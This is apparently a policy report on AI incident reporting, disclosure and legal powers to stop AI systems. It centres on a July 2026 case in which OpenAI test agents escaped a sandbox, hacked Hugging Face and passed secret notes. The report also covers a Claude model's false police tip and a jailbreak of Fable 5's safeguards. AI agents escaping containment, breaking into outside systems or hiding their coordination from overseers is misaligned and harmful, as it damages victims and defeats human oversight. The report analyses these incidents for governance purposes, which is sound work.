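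The word "could" is an improvement because it covers near misses. The words "third party" would cover the attack on Hugging Face but exclude everything the agents did inside OpenAI's own network. That would leave out the warning signs, including the takeover that responders found on 5 July. Part of the proposal may also address the wrong gap. SB 53 already applies to models that a company uses only internally, and its reporting form asks about them. The breach fell outside the law mainly because three of the four limbs require serious harm.

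Some observers suspect a commercial motive. One technology executive, Darren Kimura, told Fortune that stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead, because large companies can afford new controls more easily than their competitors can (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The concern is reasonable, but the law applies only above a compute threshold, so a rival small enough to struggle with monitoring costs may well be training models that the law doesn't cover.

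Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill that Wiener also wrote. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the July breach. This is plausible, because the bill treated a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request as a possible safety incident, even if nobody was injured. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so officials would have faced much the same argument as under SB 53's fourth limb. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

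*Trust but Verify*, published on 10 November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, is the most detailed study of how to put SB 53 into practice. In it, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose what they find, and checks their claims. They call on California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and they see how to sort incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years.

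On that account, the law was meant to collect evidence of new risks, so the July result looks more serious than a technical gap. The state's reporting system collected nothing from the first publicly known case of AI agents escaping a test and hacking another company. California got its information from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and the researchers OpenAI gave access. Several contributors to the Carnegie report now work for organisations affected by its advice, one each at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

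### Would a wider duty flood the agencies?

The Office of Emergency Services reasonably resists making every cybersecurity incident reportable. Models constantly misbehave in small ways. If a company had to report every blocked attempt to reach the internet, officials could receive thousands of filings and miss a serious one. Companies would also be tempted to report everything in the same vague language, to be safe.

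The strength of this objection depends on which incidents the legislature makes reportable. Anthropic searched its own records and found four cases in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. Cases involving OpenAI, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, along with the May hijacking of a German website that Reuters tied to OpenAI's agents, brought the public total to about ten by mid-September. A duty to report every break-in at an outside organisation would therefore have produced perhaps a dozen reports in most of a year, few enough for an agency to read. The true number is probably higher, since companies found several of these cases only when they went looking, but one purpose of the duty is to get such cases found.

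It is harder to set a reporting rule for escapes that stay inside a company's own network. They are the best early warning, and no one outside the companies knows how common they are. A legislature could require companies to list them in a monthly summary, and require a 72-hour report only when an agent gained administrator-level control or reached an outside system. The EU already sets different deadlines by severity, and California's form has only four items, so a first report needn't take long to write.

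More reports would be of little use to an office that couldn't understand them. The Institute for Law & AI urges California to give both the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general access to specialists who can evaluate an incident. They need this access under the current definition too, since a general emergency agency would have difficulty judging even one report of a deceptive model.

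### What an agency may do with a report

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it gets from developers and summarise them once a year. It may also forward them. The law does not let the office question the staff involved, enter the company's premises, order a model taken offline or set conditions for a restart. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

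California's legislators seem to have expected reporting to allow more than monitoring. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they claim that it lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislature copied the passage but kept only the part about monitoring, which describes both laws more accurately.

New York and Illinois also require each large developer to file the names of three contacts who will answer the state's inquiries. An official who reads an alarming report will know whom to call and can ask what the company is doing, but would need some other law to order it to stop.

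California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the July breach, but investigations cover what a company has already done. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, but it didn't lock the research model's weights until 23 July or find the last running version until 29 July. If SB 53 had covered the breach and OpenAI had reported it on 20 July, the Office of Emergency Services could have read the report and passed it on, but it could not have used SB 53 to make OpenAI move faster.

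## Telling victims, outside investigators and the public

The state AI laws mainly concern what a developer tells the government. Other laws, such as those on stolen personal data, may require further disclosure. But the developer largely decides what the owners of a hacked system hear, which records outside researchers see, and when the public learns of an incident. Published plans rarely specify who makes these decisions. In its August technical report, OpenAI promised to clarify who makes the decisions at several steps in a response, including "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". Its examples do not include the decision to tell the public about an incident.

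### Who told whom in July 2026

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in, on Thursday 16 July, three days after it shut the attackers out. It told its users that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and advised them to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts. It said it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but didn't yet know which model was behind the attack or whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

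OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials they had found. The answers showed that the two incidents were connected, so warning a possible victim also helped the investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its own models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face and OpenAI might have made the connection sooner. The notice of 16 July contained no addresses that other companies could check against their own systems. Neither company has published when Hugging Face noticed the OpenAI server's address in its records. If Hugging Face knew the address by 17 July, it could have asked OpenAI about it privately, and OpenAI could have started investigating two days before the alert of 19 July.

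OpenAI's first public statement didn't say what data the agents had reached, how long they had access or which software they had exploited, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also described a different route into Hugging Face than Hugging Face had. When other AI executives demanded more detail, OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

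Further details emerged in stages. On 28 July, the cloud company Modal confirmed to reporters that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used accounts on four outside services during the incident. In August, it revealed more in a talk at the Black Hat conference, whose organisers had asked it to speak, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026). The full written report followed on 26 August, five weeks after the first statement.

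### The dispute over Reuters's account

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack and contacted the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story had "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them, CTech reported. Reuters later wrote that OpenAI still hadn't identified them.

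OpenAI's technical report has since supported the main claim by dating the discovery to 20 July. Any errors were probably in smaller details. According to the extract in Security Affairs' *Reuters: OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected*, Reuters reported that the companies didn't speak about the breach until about 20 July, but OpenAI may have had its contact of 17 July in mind. Reuters also counted at least a week between the first signs of trouble and the discovery. That understates the delay, because OpenAI staff had seen agents break their limits in late May.

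OpenAI's wording may have added to the confusion. On 21 July, directly after describing the attack on Hugging Face, it wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Its staff did discover the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, but a reader could conclude that they had also detected the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have cleared this up in July by publishing the date it connected the two, which would not have helped an attacker.

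### A false tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a form on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone in the area who matched a description. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators.

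Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detection took 72 days and notification took another nine, so a strict deadline for warning victims could have shortened the delay only slightly. Better monitoring would have helped much more.

Nine days is still a long time to wait before telling detectives to ignore a false lead. Anthropic was preparing a report on similar cases, which may explain the wait, but the police didn't need to hear about the other cases first. Anthropic described the impact of the incidents in that report as minimal. This incident did have minimal impact, but that was partly luck, because the tip went to spam and a detective might otherwise have followed it up.

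The police, citing "full government transparency and accountability", announced the incident before Anthropic published its report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Once a company tells a victim, it no longer controls when the public finds out, so it has a reason to delay telling the victim until its own announcement is ready. The person who decides when to warn victims should therefore not have to wait for the person who decides when to publish.

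A different criticism of Irregular's post-mortem of 14 August is that it gave a rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but no total. That rate would mean fewer than ten incidents in 100,000 simulations, but could mean almost a thousand in ten million. Irregular has to keep its competing customers' information confidential, but a single total wouldn't identify any of them. Anthropic had published both the number of incidents it found and the number of runs it searched.

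### What outside investigators may see

OpenAI set the terms on which METR and Redwood Research examined the July breach. It chose the dates, kept the right to redact, and agreed with them on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the activity, and OpenAI had also closed that model to its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for data.

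These limits affected the findings. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited the investigators back twice, and on the third visit it gave them a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. Under the original plan, the public would have received a less detailed and less accurate report that was still described as independent.

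METR also acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this concern influenced its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates air crashes.

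This criticism is too harsh on METR's findings, which contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked. It is fairer about what METR couldn't cover. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), many commentators asked why OpenAI hadn't stopped the tests after finding the message board, a question the investigators had no mandate to answer.

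Developers do have good reason to limit what material outsiders take away. At the end of August, METR (2026) disclosed security lapses of its own, including one in March that exposed a researcher's server and let attackers steal a key to METR's account for public AI models. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive data, although some sensitive model output was accessible in principle. Such lapses are a reason to have investigators read confidential records on the developer's premises, as they did at OpenAI, but a much weaker reason to narrow the questions investigators may ask.

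### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Investigators also need employees willing to talk to them. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and its main technical contact was Tomek Korbak. About a month after METR's report came out, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave a reason only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR, and provided no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni reported being criticised for talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied leaking intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's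 oversight bodies, the three researchers said they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said the breach went beyond what their letter described and that the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them in the company.

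The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the researchers shared, and Korbak says OpenAI never explained which communications were at fault. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing an assigned job. A written list of what a liaison may show investigators, with a named person to approve exceptions, would make such disputes less likely. Without that list, the next liaison has a strong reason to share as little as possible, whatever OpenAI intended.

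### Where whistleblower protection stops

SB 53 and California's older labour law protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. Any employee may tell a government agency, for example, that a developer has concealed a critical safety incident or isn't following its published framework. SB 53 also protects employees who warn of some dangers that involve no violation of the law, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be specific and substantial and must stem from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly.

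These employees may take such a warning to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief the board every quarter.

The Institute for Law & AI identifies several gaps in SB 53's whistleblower protections. The law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, and it doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when danger is imminent. The state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations. Employees can also sue for damages, which may deter a large company more than the fine.

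METR isn't a public authority, so SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an employee who gave it confidential material without permission. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify, because SB 53 covers reports to managers, but Korbak would have to show that the warnings concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. That could be hard for someone who saw agents escape a sandbox without harming anyone.

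### Different details for different audiences

Much of the conflict over disclosure comes from treating it as a single decision. Victims, officials, evaluators and the public need different information at different times, and a plan can specify who will inform each group and by when.

| Audience | What it needs | When | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | The accounts, credentials and machines involved, and someone to call | Within hours, even if the cause is unknown | How the company trained the model |
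| Officials | Whether the activity is continuing, who else is exposed and what the company has stopped | By the legal deadline, or sooner if others are in danger | Raw logs, until someone asks for them |
| Outside evaluators | Logs, transcripts and staff to question | Within days, before records disappear | Secrets unrelated to the incident |
| The public | What happened, whether it is over, who is investigating and when to expect an update | Soon after victims can protect themselves | Working attack methods and unpatched flaws |

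Companies have the strongest case for withholding early detail from the public when attackers can still use the flaw. OpenAI didn't name the vulnerable software on 21 July, while it was working with the vendor on a patch, because other companies ran the same product. It named the software a week later. Hugging Face described the two weaknesses the agents had used to get in, but it had already fixed them. Even an account of a repaired flaw can give imitators ideas, so a company may reasonably leave out the exact commands.

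First accounts are also often wrong. Early reports suggested that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, but METR later counted about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI first called the main model "pre-release", then clarified on 28 July that it had never intended to release the model. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes don't mean public reporting failed, provided companies date their corrections instead of silently editing the text. Hugging Face set a good example in its first notice by stating what it didn't know.

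Neither argument justifies delaying notice to victims. Victims need to know which credentials an intruder holds, and they can replace those credentials before anyone has identified the intruder.

Dividing information this way makes it easier for a company to give the public a misleading version, so somebody who has seen the fuller records needs to check what it publishes. METR was well placed to do this in August, but it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the agreed scope. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

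## Who may legally order an AI system stopped

An agency that receives a report about a dangerous AI system can't stop the system unless a law gives it that power. Few governments have powers that suit a general-purpose model. The European Union has the most developed ones, which the European Commission has been able to use since 2 August 2026. American officials can investigate and sue a developer afterwards, but no American AI law lets them halt a running model.

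### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Commission itself supervises the providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Its powers range from asking questions to imposing fines, and it can use some of them only after an earlier step.

The Commission can begin by requesting information. Article 91 of the AI Act entitles it to a provider's technical documentation and to anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline.

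Under Article 92, the AI Office may then evaluate the model after consulting a board of the member states. It may do so only if the information it received was not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, typically after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out what access the Commission may request when it evaluates a model. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It may also ask for every level of access the provider gives its own employees, and may require the provider to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. METR and Redwood Research had far less access when they examined the July breach.

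Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers its own commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

A large provider that fails to comply with the Commission's request, even through negligence, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover under Article 101. Before imposing a fine, the Commission shows the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to respond.

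Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its powers end with fines. The first claim seems to conflict with Article 93, which lists restriction, withdrawal and recall. The second is more accurate, because the Commission cannot shut down a model itself. If a company refuses to withdraw a model, the Commission's main recourse is to fine the company.

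If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach before anyone has heard the company's defence.

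Interim orders are the closest thing the EU has to an emergency stop for general-purpose models, but their legal basis may be weak. The Commission adopted the regulation that provides for them under two articles of the AI Act that deal with evaluations and fines, and Article 93 doesn't mention interim orders. A company that received one could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators never granted.

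A more basic problem is that restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market. The research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was running in an internal test and had never been on the market, so the Commission would have had nothing to withdraw. It might have asked OpenAI to suspend the tests to reduce systemic risk, but only after an evaluation, which could hardly have been finished in time.

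### Stop buttons for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and credit, and AI in some regulated products. Article 14 requires the provider to build such a system so that the person overseeing it can bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or something similar. Under Article 26, if the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national regulator.

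The people closest to an AI system therefore have the power to stop it. As Perez points out, no public authority may switch the system off directly. A national regulator can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system within a set period of at most 15 working days, and can act itself if the company doesn't. That is reasonable for a hiring tool that discriminates, but much too slow for an agent that is breaking into computers.

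Perez also finds gaps in the duties. The deployer must monitor for danger using the provider's instructions, and has no independent way to find what the provider missed. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model and is better able to stop it. The Act also doesn't define a safe state. A hiring tool is safe once it stops ranking people, but stopping an agent partway through a series of payments may cause problems whichever moment the overseer picks.

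None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it moved the main high-risk obligations, including Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses. For AI in regulated products, they apply from August 2028. The package also widened the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For now, the EU can act against the general-purpose models these systems are built on, but it can't enforce the requirement for a stop button.

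### How the EU has handled the summer's incidents

The Commission's new powers took effect three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. On 31 July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each briefed them before going public, but left open whether the Commission would follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office was then adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported. Agence Europe had earlier put the office's staff at 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety.

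The Commission's first regulatory move was to send information requests in late August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

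Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. On the panel's advice, the AI Office that month asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitored their models, according to Punto Informatico. It also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

Citing anonymous sources, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

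Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine. The Commission can evaluate a model or request measures without opening them, so it could already have done either. Nearly five months after the attack, it had publicly used only the first of its powers. This may not be a failure, because OpenAI had shut down the research model by the end of July and the emergency was over. But it means nobody knows how fast the Commission could act if a model were still causing damage. Politics may also slow it down, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

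### Whether the research exemption covers an escaped model

The Commission can't fine anyone if the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market applies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the drafters were presumably thinking of deliberate trials, and it is unclear whether a model's escape turns a test into a real-world one.

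A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

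This reading is sensible, but it would mean the Act applied only after the escape. OpenAI would then have had no duty under it to take the precautions that would have mattered most in July, such as assessing the risk and closing the sandbox, because those had to come before the escape. Bloomberg's sources mentioned a different theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That theory would cover the precautions, but it seems hard to reconcile with the official's assurance that the rules don't apply during testing.

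The Commission's third argument starts from internal use. Its guidance *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. An exception covers models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others, provided that nobody's rights are affected and the model doesn't carry systemic risk. The last condition would exclude most frontier models from the exception.

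How well this fits the July breach depends on what counts as putting a system into service. An ExploitGym run looks like a test in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI's research model was also available to other teams for other work. The Commission's case would be stronger if those teams relied on it for their daily jobs.

The Commission told MLex that internal use, including this kind of testing, "might" constitute market placement, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty." He wants the Commission to clarify its interpretation soon, and thinks legislators would have to update the Act if the exemption covers escaped models. Companies also have a fair interest in clarity, because a laboratory that doesn't know whether the law covers its tests can't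 tell which precautions the law requires.

### What American officials can and can't do

The main federal text is Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which the government could examine a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also does not specify who may order a model halted once it is in use. It assigns tasks to the heads of several departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, the Treasury and the National Security Agency, but puts none of them in charge. When the government forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models that same month, it used export controls instead.

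On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It recommends internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no provision for stopping a system.

At the state level, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports about critical safety incidents but don't give any official the power to interrupt the model. The closest provision Perez found in American AI law is in California's AI Transparency Act, which concerns labels. If a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the customer must stop using the system. State and local government lawyers can ask a court to enforce that, but everyone else can keep using their copies.

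State attorneys general are in a stronger position after the event. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. Axios reported that other attorneys general asked the company to preserve its internal documents. Such investigations can reveal facts that a company would prefer to keep private, including who decided what on 27 June.

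An attorney general who finds a violation can sue for penalties or ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. Texas's AI law, for example, allows an injunction against further violations. A federal court won't grant a preliminary injunction on the mere possibility of irreparable harm, which is often all anyone can show before an AI system does damage. The attorney general also has to learn about the problem, find a law that covers it and get a hearing before a judge, but an agent can do a lot of harm within a few hours.

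Officials can sometimes order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. The regulator had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had deleted them, because an outsider can't easily confirm that no copies remain.

American regulators act fastest where the activity needs a permit. In October 2023, California's motor vehicle department suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The department could do this because companies need its permission to run driverless taxis in the state. A developer needs no permit to run a general-purpose model, so regulators have no permit to suspend.

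### Seven binding rules among forty

Perez reviewed forty laws, standards and policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system. A text qualified if it gave an authority the power to order a halt, gave a company the duty to carry one out, or required developers to build in a way to stop the system.

| Rule | Who can stop it or order a stop | When | What stops |
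|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission; national regulators; overseers and deployers from December 2027 | When necessary and appropriate; when a system presents a risk | A model's or system's availability; a deployer's use |
| California AI Transparency Act | The developer, with courts as a backstop | A customer has disabled the labelling of AI content | That customer's use |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators | The provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious | The service |
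| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider; regulators | A major security threat; a refusal to correct, or a serious case | The service |
| Korea, informatisation act | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| Korea, AI act (2026) | The science minister | An investigation finds a violation | The violation, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, AI law (2025) | Developers and providers; state agencies | A serious incident | The system |

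The figure of seven out of forty makes legal coverage look worse than it is, because thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots and about a quarter are technical standards, international principles and company policies with little or no legal force. Perez also left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as the vehicle codes that give regulators like California's motor vehicle department their powers. Gaps in the seven matter more than their number. Only the EU's covers general-purpose models as such, and none sets out who coordinates a stop when several companies run parts of the system, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again.

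The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries' public arrangements as of August. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling AI deployment or for reporting incidents.

Korea has the most direct power on paper. Since 2020, the head of any central government agency has been able to ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Unlike most of the triggers in the table, this one doesn't require that the company has admitted a problem or has already been found to have broken a rule.

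The science minister may only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown that the company cannot carry out. Dozens of officials could make the demand, and no one is designated to lead. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system and covers emergency shutdown only by funding research into how it might work. The July breach would probably not have met the Korean test, because nobody's life was in danger.

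Under Vietnam's law, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident and notify the authorities. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary.

China has included AI in its general national emergency system. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied those phases to generative AI in guidelines with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

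This gives China an established system for mobilising people and resources, a job the United States and the EU have not clearly assigned for AI. But Zhang and colleagues judge that China's preparation for AI catastrophes is still underdeveloped, and that existing rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The powers to halt a service have a similar focus. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation. Perez describes suspension as the last step in an escalation that starts with warnings, but the translated text also allows it when "the circumstances are serious", so regulators may not have to wait for a refusal.

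The 2026 measures, which cover services that imitate human companions, come closer to an incident plan. They require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. No other rule in Perez's survey requires anyone to save evidence when they stop a system.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez took 1,400 incidents from a May 2026 copy and dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently read the reports on each incident and recorded what had stopped the system, whether anyone could have stopped it and, where a stop was missing, what it would have required. Perez settled their disagreements,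 some personally and others by rules fixed beforehand.

In 972 incidents (about 80%), nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as stopping it. The 972 therefore include a security robot that knocked into a child at a shopping mall in 2016 and went back to its patrol, although the mall withdrew its robots within days.

Automatic cutoffs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies decided on 76, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and the remaining 34 were cutoffs by platforms or cloud providers.

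In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something was missing, which Perez classes as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126. Authority was missing for COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Stopping it was technically possible, but nobody had set up an institution to review, suspend or withdraw it, and it stayed in use despite years of evidence about its errors and racial bias. Technology was missing when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry in 2016. An order to stop wouldn't have helped the driver, because the car's cameras couldn't pick the lorry out against a bright sky.

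Authority was the missing element in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of cases of societal harm and 83% of cases of harm from false or abusive information, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. The share falls as systems become more autonomous, from 87% for ordinary tools to 14% for systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision.

The headline split depends on one classification choice, as Perez acknowledges. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, reasoning that victims lack a right to have the material removed. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Someone who thought the real obstacle was the difficulty of detecting such content could move all 249 to the other column, which would reduce the legal share from 80% to about 41%.

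The cases were also hard to code. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether anyone could have stopped it in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and found that five needed correcting. The database includes only reported incidents. If someone stopped a system before it did any harm, there was probably nothing to report, so the true rate of stops is likely higher than 20%.

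The figures on autonomous systems matter most for frontier models, but they rest on the least data. Perez found 35 cases in which an autonomous system went unstopped because something was missing, and in 30 of them the missing element was technology. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. The data ends before the summer of 2026. The case of OpenAI's agents only partly fits this pattern. OpenAI was able to end its test runs once it decided to, so it seems to have had a way to stop them in the weeks before 19 July and not used it. But it then needed ten days to find every copy of the model, which suggests a technical gap as well.

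## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic, the one clear case of a state forcing a frontier model offline. The controls covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model.

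Within three days, officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July.

### The afternoon of 12 June

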